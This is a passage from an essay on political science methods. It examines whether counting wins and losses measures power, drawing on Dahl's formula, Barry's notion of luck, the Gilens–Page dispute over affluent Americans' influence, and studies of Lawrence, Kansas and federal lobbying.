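Suppose a school superintendent wanted fifty new teachers but asked for twenty because he expected the board to refuse the rest. The other thirty would be a foreseen defeat, and they could easily matter more than the eye tests and library funds that Dahl counted. But the superintendent might have asked for fewer because of the mayor, who appointed the board, or voters who disliked higher taxes. Dahl considered the board an effective weapon, so he should have studied its decisions. Domhoff's conclusion still needs evidence that a different board would have given the schools more money.

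A researcher could look for that evidence by comparing what the schools first asked for with what the board allowed, and by checking whether the requests grew when the board's membership changed. A comparison like Crenson's might also work, because Domhoff says most cities did not leave school finances to a board of this kind. If similar cities without one spent about the same on their schools, the board probably made little difference.

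### Which defeats can a researcher recover?

Lost attempts are the easiest to recover, because someone made them and someone else usually received them. A researcher can look for letters, petitions, draft agendas and early budget requests, and interview people who lost. Domhoff's search of the Chamber of Commerce's files shows how much documents can add, but interviews matter more for people who keep no records.

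At least two people know about a private warning, as Logue and the bankers did about Orange Street. A researcher should check that the plan existed before the warning, that its sponsor dropped or changed it soon afterwards, and that the sponsor had no other good reason to do so, such as the loss of a federal grant. The researcher should also ask both sides, because people who gave a warning may exaggerate its effect, while a mayor may prefer to say that the plan was never serious.

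Foreseen defeats are much harder to trace because they may exist only in one person's mind. Internal memos, diaries and abandoned drafts sometimes explain why an official gave up on an idea. Wolfinger noted that Bachrach and Baratz themselves expected direct questioning to help little, partly because people may be unaware of what happened or want to conceal it. Even a clear memo shows only what its writer expected. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that people sometimes misread what others want, so the mayor could drop a scheme that the business association would have welcomed. The association would have affected the decision, but counting the dropped scheme as its success would make no sense.

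Surveys can find grievances that residents never raised by asking what they would like to change and whether they have ever asked for it. Bachrach and Baratz had a survey of Baltimore residents, but according to Wolfinger they hardly used it. A survey can show that half of a district's tenants want repairs, but not who, if anyone, kept them from asking. These grievances should be reported alongside the count, as a description of what the city never considered.

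Recovered cases should have their own column, because their number depends on how hard the researcher looked. Someone who searches the business association's files for warnings but never asks the union about its own warnings will find that business was powerful. Stating how many recovered cases would change the result also helps. In the example ledger, if only one of the two dropped schemes is genuine, the mayor still leads the association by 44% to 33%. If the researcher finds a third dropped scheme, the association leads by 45% to 36%.

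## Does a record of wins measure power?

Even a ledger with every unrecorded defeat restored would list only what happened, and Dahl's own definition of power requires more than that. In symbols, his measure of A's power over an outcome is

M = *p*₁ − *p*₂

where *p*₁ is the probability of the outcome if A acts and *p*₂ is its probability if A does not. A count of successes has no second term. If taxes go up after a president appeals for them on television, the president gets one success, whether the appeal made all the difference or none. Morriss described the New Haven study in *Power in New Haven* as Dahl's attempt to apply his own concept of power to a real community, so it seems fair to hold the count to this standard.

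Dahl also imagined a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely suggests the book, the chance doesn't change and M is 0. If he threatens to fail Jones for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred and M is 0.98. If Jones happens to read the book after the polite suggestion, that would be counted as a success for Dahl, even though his suggestion had no effect.

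Dahl's measure of power, M, can even be negative. In his example, he asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request makes the boy go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed home. A count of successes would record the same failure if the son had ignored the request.

### Senators who follow the winner

Dahl and two colleagues, March and Nasatir, tried to apply the formula by ranking 34 senators who had all held office throughout the years the ranking covered. Ideally, they would have known how often the Senate passed a measure when a senator worked for it, worked against it, or did nothing. If these chances are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, the senator's support adds 0.2 and the senator's opposition subtracts 0.1, for a total influence of 0.3. This total equals 0.7 − 0.4, so the 0.5 chance of passage when the senator does nothing cancels out.

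Nobody had recorded which senators did nothing before a vote. The researchers had only the roll calls, so they treated each senator's vote as evidence of what the senator had worked for.

The researchers then compared senators in pairs. Senator George ranks above Senator Knowland if the Senate is more likely to pass a measure that George favours and Knowland opposes than one that Knowland favours and George opposes. The 34 senators form 561 pairs, of which the researchers tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy. Dahl found the resulting rankings roughly consistent with general knowledge about the senators, which is mostly knowledge of their reputations.

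Dahl saw a more serious problem in what he called the chameleon, a senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the same way. If the guesses are always right, the Senate passes everything the chameleon votes for and nothing the chameleon votes against. The chameleon then gets the highest possible score, 1 − 0 = 1, despite influencing nobody. A satellite is a chameleon who copies one particular leader. George and Senator Hoey both ranked high in both fields. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey simply followed George, but if he did, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone.

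In principle, a researcher can solve this by treating chameleons and satellites as having done nothing. But that requires observing them before the vote, and Dahl doubted that anyone could do so for many decisions. He still thought the formula was useful, because researchers who have to use a defective measure can at least use the formula to identify the defects.

The New Haven count is less vulnerable to chameleons, since nobody scores merely by voting with the majority. But a chameleon could still score by proposing things that were about to happen anyway. For example, an alderman who hears that the mayor has the votes for new street lamps, and moves the motion first, is credited with a success.

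### Getting what you want without trying

The political philosopher Brian Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). He called the increase in this probability if you do try "decisiveness". Luck is therefore Dahl's *p*₂ for an outcome that A wants, and decisiveness is M. A success ratio estimates only their sum, *p*₁. Someone with a luck of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 0.05 will succeed far more often than someone with a luck of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 0.5.

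Barry didn't equate power with decisiveness either, because decisiveness depends on what other people happen to want. He thought actors have more power the more opposition they can overcome. If a five-member board decides by majority vote and four members always vote together against the fifth, each of the four has a success ratio of 100% and the fifth has a success ratio of 0%. Yet all five have the same power under the rules, because any member would cast the deciding vote if the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote.

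Countries can be lucky in the same way. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often. On Barry's account, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful. Such luck can end when the powerful country's interests change, as it did for the Taliban.

The political scientist Keith Dowding argued that some groups are systematically lucky because of how their society is organised. Property developers may get their way in a city where most residents also want growth. Capitalists benefit because governments facing an election avoid policies that would hurt the economy in the short run. To separate such luck from power, Dowding asked whether a group could respond if someone challenged its interests. If it couldn't, it was only lucky. He accepted that a group could be both lucky and powerful,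 and keep its power in reserve.

Dowding applied this to Crenson's study of Gary and thought US Steel was lucky that residents there found it hard to organise. In a later reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, he again connected powerlessness with such collective action problems.

Lukes and Haglund object that chance alone is an implausible explanation when outcomes match a group's interests year after year. Capitalists also constrain politicians by deciding where to invest, even if they never try to influence policy. And the difficulty of organising may itself be a result of power. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because politicians chose laws that give them little protection from being fired.

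Dowding did not mean that systematic luck is random, so part of this disagreement is about the word "luck". But the objection matters when estimating *p*₂. If developers persuaded a city to adopt generous zoning rules ten years ago, their new projects will pass easily without any lobbying. A researcher who asks only what would happen if the developers did nothing this year will find a high *p*₂ and little power. The same researcher would find much more power by choosing a starting date before the city adopted the rules.

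### Power that nobody uses

Morriss later argued in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) that power is an ability, which someone can have without exercising it. A fire brigade has the ability to put out fires even in a year without any. Wins are evidence of such an ability, but having no wins doesn't show that someone lacks it. For example, a president who never needs to use the veto still has the power to do so.

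Dahl's formula can cover abilities, because *p*₁ is the probability of the outcome *if* A acts, and A may never act. Dahl's power over Jones depends on which action the researcher has in mind. A teacher who would never threaten to fail a student still could, and so has the same ability as Dahl, although the record would contain only polite suggestions. The New Haven count omits such abilities because it starts from what people did.

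Claims about what a bank or a mayor could do are hard to disprove. The best evidence for them comes from someone in a similar position who did act. If a bank in a neighbouring city got a project cancelled by threatening to withdraw its loans, that is a good reason to think the local bank could do the same. The evidence is weaker if the neighbouring mayor had no other lender and the local mayor does.

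### Average and affluent Americans

The largest dispute over wins and influence is about national policy in the United States. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used survey questions about 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. For each change, they estimated support among average Americans (the 50th percentile of income) and affluent Americans (the 90th). They also recorded where major interest groups stood and whether the change happened within four years.

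They then estimated how strongly each group's preferences predicted policy, first separately and then together. Bashir (2015) reprints the results in a critique of their work:

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average Americans | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The right-hand column is meant to estimate the missing term. It compares policies that had similar support from the affluent and from interest groups but different levels of support from average Americans. If more support from average Americans does not make such a policy more likely to be adopted, their support seems to have no effect of its own. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence". In Dahl's terms, average Americans would be satellites of the affluent, though they need not have followed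 them deliberately.

The problem is that average and affluent Americans wanted nearly the same things. Their levels of support correlate at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir therefore simulated data with the same correlation and set the influence of average Americans himself. When he set it at about 0.4, more than half the figure for the affluent, the method still estimated it as practically zero in over 20% of trials. He calculated that a true value of 0.41 was about 40% as likely as 0.03 to produce the published result, so that result only weakly favours the lower figure.

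Other critics, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, counted wins in *When do the Rich Win?* They found that majorities of affluent and average Americans were on the same side for 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. In the other 185 cases, the affluent got their way 98 times and average Americans 87 times (47%). Political scientists call this kind of measure *preference attainment*, because it records how often people get what they want, whatever the reason. On this evidence, average Americans do not generally lose when they disagree with the affluent.

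However, these wins include a lot of luck, because most proposed changes fail. Only 60 of the 185 changes happened, and average Americans opposed the change in 107 of the disagreements. If every change had the same 32% chance of happening, regardless of who wanted it, average Americans would have won about 98 disagreements and the affluent about 87, which is the reverse of what happened.

Bashir reports that 23% of changes happened when neither group favoured them. Combining his figures with those of Branham and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what each group's support adds:

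| Who favoured the change | Policies | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |
| Average Americans only | 78 | 26% |
| The affluent only | 107 | 37% |
| Both groups | 978 | About 39% |

Majority support from the affluent is associated with an increase of 13 or 14 percentage points, and majority support from average Americans with an increase of two or three. These figures look much closer to Gilens and Page's conclusion than the 98 to 87 score does. Dahl compared George and Knowland in the same way, and here the affluent are ahead by 37% to 26%.

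The table is not conclusive. Its second row covers only 78 policies, so the 26% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Some of the policies were also parts of a single decision, like the ten parcels in the clearance scheme. Bashir found at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the affluent.

### Is it enough to get your way?

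In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, accepted that average Americans might win by coincidence and asked how much this mattered. He found that policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, even on policies that one group supported more than the other.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that a match between policy and a group's preferences is different from influence by that group. He and Page had already written that ordinary citizens often get what they want as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". He also doubted that the coincidence was large enough to satisfy the middle class. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, agreed that democracy by coincidence could be worrying but disagreed about how much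 coincidence there was.

Gilens is right to distinguish winning from having power. People who win only because they agree with someone powerful have no protection if that person changes their mind. But citizens who mainly want a particular policy may reasonably care less about who caused it, and preference attainment is a good measure of whether they got it.

In May 2026, Enns (2026) criticised another of Gilens's methods in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had tried to get around the high correlation by keeping only policies on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. This left 723 policies for comparing the poor, at the 10th percentile of income, with the affluent. Support from the affluent strongly predicted which of these policy changes happened (0.46), while support from the poor hardly did (0.02).

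Enns attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. At a given level of support, changes that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to happen. The changes that the poor supported most strongly tended to be the other kind. Within each kind, a change was more likely to happen when more of the poor supported it, but when Gilens pooled the two kinds, support from the poor seemed to make no difference. Enns simulated a country in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly the published result.

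Enns then corrected the flaw by matching the two kinds of policy so that each had the same spread of support. He tried the corrected method on three simulated countries:

| Who influences policy in the simulation | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are nearly the same in all three, so the corrected method can't distinguish a group with influence from a satellite. Enns concludes that these data can't show whether policy responds to any particular income group. He also thinks Gilens and Page's combined analysis depends too much on their estimate of survey error, which nobody can know exactly.

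The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much this changes. In a published exchange with Enns (Gelman, 2026, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?*), he pointed out that changes are still more likely to happen when the affluent like them more than the poor do, which sounded to him much like the usual understanding of Gilens's work. Enns answered that this may not be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, so a better chance of passing the cut would hardly have pleased most of the affluent. He suspects that something else explains the pattern, such as organised interests or billionaires whose views happen to be closer to those of the affluent.

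If he is right, the affluent are lucky in Barry's sense. They may also be the wrong people to study. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns compares this to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. He and Gelman agree that the surveys can't measure the influence of the truly rich, and Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top.

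The claim that average Americans have almost no influence was probably too strong, but the evidence doesn't establish equal influence either. Even nearly two thousand policies were not enough to separate the influence of the groups being compared, because those groups so rarely wanted different things.

### Beating an opponent

Pluralists could reply that they never relied on agreement. Polsby thought open conflict came close to an experiment, and repeated wins over opposition seem like good evidence of power. In the example ledger, five of the eight decisions were contested. Counting only those gives the mayor and the teachers' union two successes each and the business association one. The mayor no longer leads the union, because two of the mayor's four successes, the library budget and the eye tests, had no opponents. The union also has the best success ratio, winning two of its three contested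 attempts, while the association won one of two and the mayor two of five.

This is an improvement, since it removes some of the easiest wins. But an opponent's presence doesn't tell a researcher how likely the result was. The council may have disliked the charter reform so much that it would have failed without the union. Suppose someone who knows the city well estimates the missing term for each contested win:

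| Contested win | Chance of this result if the winner acts | Chance if the winner stays out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor passes the clearance scheme | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mayor blocks the promotion rule | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Association blocks the tax | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Union blocks the pay scale | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Union blocks the charter reform | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the decisions are comparable enough to add together, the mayor's total is 0.9, the association's 0.5 and the union's 0.4. The union has twice as many contested wins as the association but made less difference. The mayor also had some power over the tax, despite losing, because the tax had a 0.3 chance of passing against the association's opposition and presumably none if the mayor had never proposed it.

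A long series of wins can rule out coincidence only when the researcher knows how often such proposals fail anyway. Suppose a bank opposes ten proposals and all ten fail. If each had an even chance of failing without the bank's opposition, the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand, so the bank probably had something to do with it. If nine in ten such proposals fail anyway, the chance is 35%, and the bank's record is very weak evidence of influence.

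Even then, repeated wins don't show whether the winner is a chameleon, someone who takes whichever side is expected to win, because a chameleon wins contested votes as reliably as uncontested ones. They also don't distinguish the bank's influence from that of an ally who always takes the same side. Repeated wins are much better evidence when the winner took a position early, before anyone could guess the result, and when the usual allies were sometimes on the other side.

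### Estimating the missing term

The easiest way to estimate *p*₂ is to find out what position everyone held before the participant acted. Dahl imagined that two-thirds of the Democratic senators had a 0.6 chance of supporting federal aid to education. Nothing Dahl did would change that, but full support from Senator Johnson, the majority leader, might raise it to 0.8. A vote count by party officials before Johnson began work would be evidence for the 0.6.

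Prior positions also make preference attainment more informative. Suppose a union wants the city to spend $9 million on libraries, and the city spends exactly that. If council members' statements from before the union's campaign point to a budget of $8.5 million, the union can take credit for at most the last half million. But the council members may have adjusted those statements to what they expected the union to do, or changed their minds later for other reasons.

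Better information about preferences doesn't remove the need for a comparison. Enns cites a study of California by Brunner, Ross and Washington, who compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the richest and poorest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They found no evidence that lower income meant less representation. Votes on actual proposals may be a better guide to what people want than surveys, but the study still measured only whether legislators' votes matched residents' preferences, which could happen by coincidence even if legislators ignored the poor.

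Natural experiments use an event that changes who has power for reasons unrelated to the decisions. In the 1990s, India began reserving a third of its village council leaderships for women, choosing the villages at random. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared councils with and without a reserved leadership in parts of West Bengal and Rajasthan. Councils that had to have a woman as leader invested more in drinking water, which women in both places complained about more than men did. Because the choice of villages was random, the other councils show what would have happened without the reservation. The comparison measures the effect of reserving the office for a woman, but not how much influence any one leader had.

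Few cities choose their mayors by lot, so a researcher studying mayors would need to rely on weaker evidence, such as a very close election or an official's sudden death. If Lee had narrowly lost in 1953, New Haven's redevelopment under his opponent would have been informative, but it would still have been evidence from only one city. Comparing many cities with close elections would provide better evidence about mayors in general, but would be much less useful for deciding whether Lee deserved his reputation.

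In a randomised trial, the researcher decides by chance who acts or who receives something. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's lower house the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This is direct evidence that public opinion can influence votes, which the surveys of average and affluent Americans could not provide. But the trial covered only one proposal in one state, and the effect depended on someone delivering the poll. Researchers can test advice from an AI system in the same way, by giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

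A teachers' union could run its own trial by tossing a coin to decide which of its minor requests to campaign for. If the city grants 70% of the requests with a campaign and 40% of those without one, the estimate of M is 0.3. With ten requests in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference that large. The union would need roughly 40 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The union would be unwilling to toss a coin over teachers' pay, so the trial would measure only its power over minor matters.

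For a few large decisions like the clearance scheme, a researcher will usually have to rely on prior positions and an explicit guess. Even a rough guess can be useful. With the other estimates in the table unchanged, the mayor stays ahead of the association unless the scheme had at least an even chance of passing without the mayor, and someone who knows the council can judge whether that is plausible.

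## What did later counts of winners and losers find?

According to *Who Rules in Local Communities* (Rice, 1982), a review of the debate, Kent Jennings studied Atlanta after Hunter and found pluralism where Hunter had found an elite. Atlanta may have changed in the meantime, but Jennings's result makes it harder to argue that Hunter and Dahl disagreed only because they studied different cities. Rice quotes the sociologist John Walton, who thought that researchers' disciplines tended to determine their methods, and their methods tended to determine what they found.

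### Did both methods find the same leaders?

In the early 1960s, Linton Freeman and colleagues compared several ways of identifying leaders in Syracuse, New York. Reputation mostly pointed to the heads of large organisations, while participation in decisions more often pointed to government staff and employees of those organisations, who did the actual work. The lists could differ even if nobody was mistaken, because a bank president with a reputation for power may send a vice-president to the meetings. A researcher who treats the bank as the participant will find more agreement between the lists than one who scores the two people separately.

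The methods agreed better in small places. L. Vaughn Blankenship used both in two small communities in New York State and reported "considerable overlap". Robert Presthus, who also compared two small towns, thought sociologists and political scientists had partly been describing the same thing. In his view, sociologists found a monopoly of power and called it elitism, while political scientists found an oligopoly and gave it the more flattering name of pluralism. Rice concludes that different methods lead to similar results. This seems too optimistic, because a small town has few potential leaders, so two lists of them are bound to share names.

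In a 1971 study of two rural communities in southern Ohio, Given and Mitchell asked 18 well-informed residents of one community who had influence there. Six people received at least four mentions, and all six held a senior post or a board seat in a local bank, business or hospital. Reputation for influence was therefore associated with formal position, as it had been in Syracuse, but holding such a position does not show that a person got any proposals adopted.

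Lawrence, Kansas, a university town of 56,000 people, provides a better test. Schumaker contacted the 100 people whom a reputational study had ranked as the most influential in town. Only 45% said they had been directly involved in any of the 29 varied issues he was studying, which spanned ten years. The rest would have scored zero in a count like Dahl's. Some of them may have worked through other people or cared about other issues, but the list is still a poor guide to who made the decisions he studied.

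### How Schumaker scored an issue

The issues reached the agenda of Lawrence's governing bodies between 1977 and 1987. They included four proposed shopping malls, a research park, the closing of rural schools, a birthing room at the hospital and the regulation of drug paraphernalia. Schumaker interviewed 36 officials and 203 other people who had played a central part, and drew on five surveys of 269 to 611 residents each for the public's preferences.

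His unit was the whole issue, however many votes it took. Eleven years of argument over the airport therefore count once. To score the outcome, he asked participants how satisfied they were with it, from 0 for highly dissatisfied to 100 for highly satisfied, and took the average for each side. The score is

(100 + supporters' satisfaction − opponents' satisfaction) / 2

The score is 100 if the supporters of a change are completely satisfied and its opponents completely dissatisfied, as happened with a disputed parking lot. If both sides are moderately satisfied, with averages of 75, the score is 50. This lets Schumaker record a compromise, which Dahl could not do with his three outcomes. Schumaker treated a land dispute called the Bluffs, which scored 52.5, as a virtual tie.

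The formula gives a score of 50 both to a settlement that pleases everybody and to one that everybody hates. This matters little for finding out who won. A bigger problem is that satisfaction depends on expectations. Opponents who expected to lose everything may be fairly content with a small concession, and the score will then understate how much of the change went through.

Schumaker next worked out what share of elected representatives, administrators, group leaders, individual activists, citizens and "notables" had supported the change. The notables were the 35 people whom others most often named as having money or social standing. Each of these six types won an issue if most of its members were on the winning side. For group leaders, he weighted each group so that a club of ten would not count as much as the Chamber of Commerce. The weight was the number of the group's leaders and activists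 on the issue, plus the size of its membership multiplied by how united the members were.

This is a count of preference attainment, so citizens can win on an issue that most of them don't know about. Only a quarter of residents had heard of the Bluffs dispute. Schumaker therefore used the preferences of the "attentive public", the people who knew about an issue and had a clear opinion on it. They made up about 20% to 60% of citizens, depending on the issue.

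### Whose wishes prevailed in Lawrence?

| Type of participant | Issues won | Correlation with outcomes | Effect with the other types held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives | 88% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Citizens | 72% | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Notables | 72% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Individual activists | 71% | 0.43 | −0.19 |
| Group leaders | 70% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Administrators | 65% | 0.33 | −0.24 |

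Every type of participant won well over half of the time, largely because the types often agreed. On nine issues, no type was mainly on the losing side. With those issues excluded, representatives still won 82% of the time, but citizens' win rate fell from 72% to 56% and administrators' from 65% to 47%.

The conflicts are more informative. Schumaker names the winner in ten disputes between most representatives and most of the attentive public. The representatives won seven and the citizens won three, including one decided by a referendum, in which the representatives had no say over the result. By a rough count from his tables, notables and citizens disagreed on about seven issues, and each won around half. Notables got the parking lot, while citizens stopped two of the malls. Schumaker found no issue on which the notables prevailed against a majority of the officials making the decision.

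The last column of the table comes from a regression like Gilens and Page's. Only the figure for representatives was statistically significant, and Schumaker concluded that they alone had significant direct power. But with 28 issues and six types of participant, the estimates for notables and citizens are too imprecise to rule out a fair amount of influence.

Representatives could also be expected to do well, because they had the legal power to decide most of these issues. The regression doesn't show who changed the representatives' minds, and their position had a correlation of 0.65 with the position of most organised groups. If the Chamber of Commerce persuades three commissioners that a research park is a good idea, and they vote for it for that reason, the regression attributes the decision to the commissioners because they gave final consent. Schumaker acknowledges that groups may have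 had indirect power of this kind.

His case histories are more helpful here. Lifeline, a proposed welfare programme, had the support of 60% of the attentive public, but commissioners guessed that only about 30% were in favour, because most of the activists they heard from opposed it. Some notables set up an alternative charity, Warm Hearts, which helped convince wavering commissioners that the city did not need the programme. The notables never had to overrule anybody. Lifeline counts as a win for them in the table, and so does the drug paraphernalia issue, where nobody could distinguish their actions from general public pressure.

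The 88% figure may also be somewhat too high. Schumaker asked representatives in 1984, after nearly all of the issues were over, what they had personally favoured in the end. Several gave answers that differed from their votes. People tend to remember having agreed with a decision that turned out well, and any official who misremembered in this way would have had a defeat counted as a success.

Public preferences can also follow decisions. In 1973, voters rejected a bond to improve the airport. Officials kept arguing for the project, found federal money and proceeded in small steps, and public support grew over the next decade. This is counted as a win for the citizens, although the officials may have influenced the citizens more than the citizens influenced them.

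### One vote on several questions

Some outcomes were hard to code even with good evidence. In 1977, Lawrence held a referendum on a package that would have created wards, introduced a directly elected full-time mayor and abolished the post of city manager. Voters rejected it, and the result was counted as a win for the citizens. But later surveys found more support than opposition for both the wards and the elected mayor. Most people wanted to keep the manager, and they could do so only by rejecting the whole package. Politicians took the result as a mandate against wards and dropped the subject.

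Voters also rejected a monthly fee on water bills to pay for a study of how to manage stormwater. Surveys in 1984 and 1986 found that twice as many people supported managing stormwater as opposed it, so voters had objected to the fee. Counting the policy and the fee as separate decisions would have given the citizens one success and one failure.

The vote on the city manager, Buford Watson, is hard to classify for a different reason. Two of the five commissioners wanted him to resign and two strongly supported him. The fifth, Marci Francisco, had complaints about Watson but knew that dismissing him would provoke intense public hostility. She decided to keep him and review him regularly. Either she followed her own judgment and got what she wanted, or she gave in to his supporters and the influence was theirs. Schumaker accepted her account that she had sought a middle way, but admitted that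 representatives themselves can't always tell whether they are using their own judgment or giving in to pressure.

### Which groups won?

Schumaker found 54 organised groups, besides the local newspaper, that had taken part in at least one issue. Most took part in only one.

| Group | Issues it initiated | Issues it took a side on | Winning percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lawrence Journal-World* (newspaper) | 0 | 26 | 77% |
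| Downtown Lawrence Association | 0 | 4 | 75% |
| Chamber of Commerce | 5 | 16 | 67% |
| Oread Neighborhood Association | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| Development corporations | 5 | 7 | 28% |
| East Lawrence Improvement Association | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Social service organisations | 1 | 3 | 0% |

The newspaper has the best record of these, but it never initiated anything. Like Dahl's chameleon senator, it could wait for other people's proposals and choose a side. The development corporations initiated five of the seven issues they took part in and lost most of them. Their low success rate reflects how hard it is to get a project adopted at least as much as any lack of influence.

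Groups with more upper-class members won somewhat more often, and groups with more members from racial minorities won somewhat less often. Both relationships became insignificant when Schumaker controlled for what the groups were asking for, how united they were and how many other groups supported them. These factors explain part of the gap in success but do not reduce it. The best predictor of defeat was asking for a special benefit at public expense. Schumaker saw little evidence that officials discriminated against residents for being poorer. But poor neighbourhoods have more reason than rich ones to ask for public money, so a rule of refusing special benefits can unintentionally disadvantage them.

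Larger groups and groups with more active participants won barely more often than others. United groups and groups with allies did better.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The most ambitious count of this kind covers lobbying of the federal government. To avoid studying only famous fights, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, so that the most active were the most likely to appear. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to pay for social workers' visits to nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

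The researchers scored each side of an issue, counting everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides. Typically one side wanted a change and the other wanted to prevent it. The researchers recorded whether each side got all, some or none of what it wanted. A second measure gave more points to sides that achieved more extensive changes. They took both measures at the end of the two-year Congress in which they had found the issue and again after the next one.

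Every member of a side receives the same score, however little it did. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually oppose each other, joined forces to ask Congress for more money for patients without adequate insurance. Each company put $5,000 into the campaign, and each activist group put in $500. The campaign succeeded, and all of them got full credit. This avoids arguments over how to divide credit for a success, but the scores don't show which members led the campaign and which did little.

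Businesses had far more resources than citizens' groups. The average company spent about $1 million on lobbying, compared with less than $180,000 for the average citizens' group, and companies had more than twice as many allies among party leaders and in the White House. Yet the correlation between an organisation's resources and its success was never higher than 0.08 on any of the measures. The researchers then asked how often the side with more of a resource won:

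| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials | 55 | 56% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Membership | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying expenditure | 64 | 52% |
| Business wealth | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies among party leaders and in the White House | 31 | 45% |

None of these figures differs significantly from an even split. Baumgartner and colleagues write that if money bought influence, the richer side should have won 80% of the time, or at least 60%. They can rule out 80%. But with 64 issues, a result of 52% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 64%, so they could easily have missed a modest advantage for the richer side.

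The researchers also discuss why money may have more influence than the figures suggest. Groups spend most when they expect a hard fight. In the dispute over trade with China, the opponents of closer ties had the House Democrats' whole vote-gathering operation behind them, but the other side had the White House, three former presidents, many businesses and the Republicans in both chambers. Each side worked harder because the other did. If spending rises with the strength of the opposition, spending and success can be uncorrelated even though each side would have done worse by spending less.

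Alliances between rich and poor groups also hide the effect of wealth. Allies win or lose together, so wealth can't predict which of them succeeds. For example, telephone companies paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3% tax on calls, and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to represent it publicly. The campaign failed, so the rich and poor groups all counted as losers.

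Existing policy is also partly the result of earlier lobbying, which a study that begins in 1999 will miss.

### The advantage of leaving things alone

Policy had not changed by the end of the first Congress in nearly seven out of ten of the Washington issues, and after four years it still had not changed in about six out of ten. A lobbyist who only ever defended existing policy could therefore have expected to win most of the time. Which side wanted no change predicted the outcome better than which side had more money.

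Trade with Cuba was a typical case. American farmers had wanted to sell food there for decades. In 2001 and in each Congress afterwards, members from farm states introduced a bill to open the market, but it never came close to passing. Cuban-Americans in Florida opposed it, and no presidential candidate wanted to lose Florida, so the defenders of the embargo clearly had influence. On many other issues, proposals failed mainly because nobody in Congress had time for them. The defenders of existing policy would have won those cases without doing anything, which Barry calls luck.

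Over the four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. People who wanted change could lose for years and then get most of what they had asked for, so a short study will often cover only years in which they lost.

The same advantage for existing policy hardly appears in Lawrence. On Schumaker's scores, 13 of the 29 issues ended closer to existing policy and 16 closer to the proposed change, including two that were nearly tied. Policy may be easier to change in local government than in Congress. The choice of issues probably also matters, since Schumaker used issues that had seemed worth asking residents about in a survey, while the Washington sample included whatever a lobbyist happened to be working on.

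Suppose people make 100 proposals, of which 60 never get a hearing, 10 lose a vote and 30 pass. A researcher who follows all 100 will find that existing policy stays in place 70% of the time, while one who starts with the 40 that reached a vote will put the figure at 25%. Dahl reconstructed decisions from motions and votes, so his method is closer to the second approach.

Publicity alone doesn't explain the difference, because issues in Washington that attracted a lot of attention from the press and government were hardly more likely to end in change than obscure ones (the correlation was 0.11 after four years). Time may explain part of it, since several of the Lawrence issues had eight or more years to reach a result.

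### Where the scoring rule changed the ranking

All three of Schumaker's measures rank the elected representatives of Lawrence first and the administrators last, but they differ on the order in between. Individual activists won 71% of the time, about as often as the notables, but their estimated effect on the outcome is slightly negative when the preferences of others are held constant. They seem mostly to have wanted what the representatives or the public also wanted.

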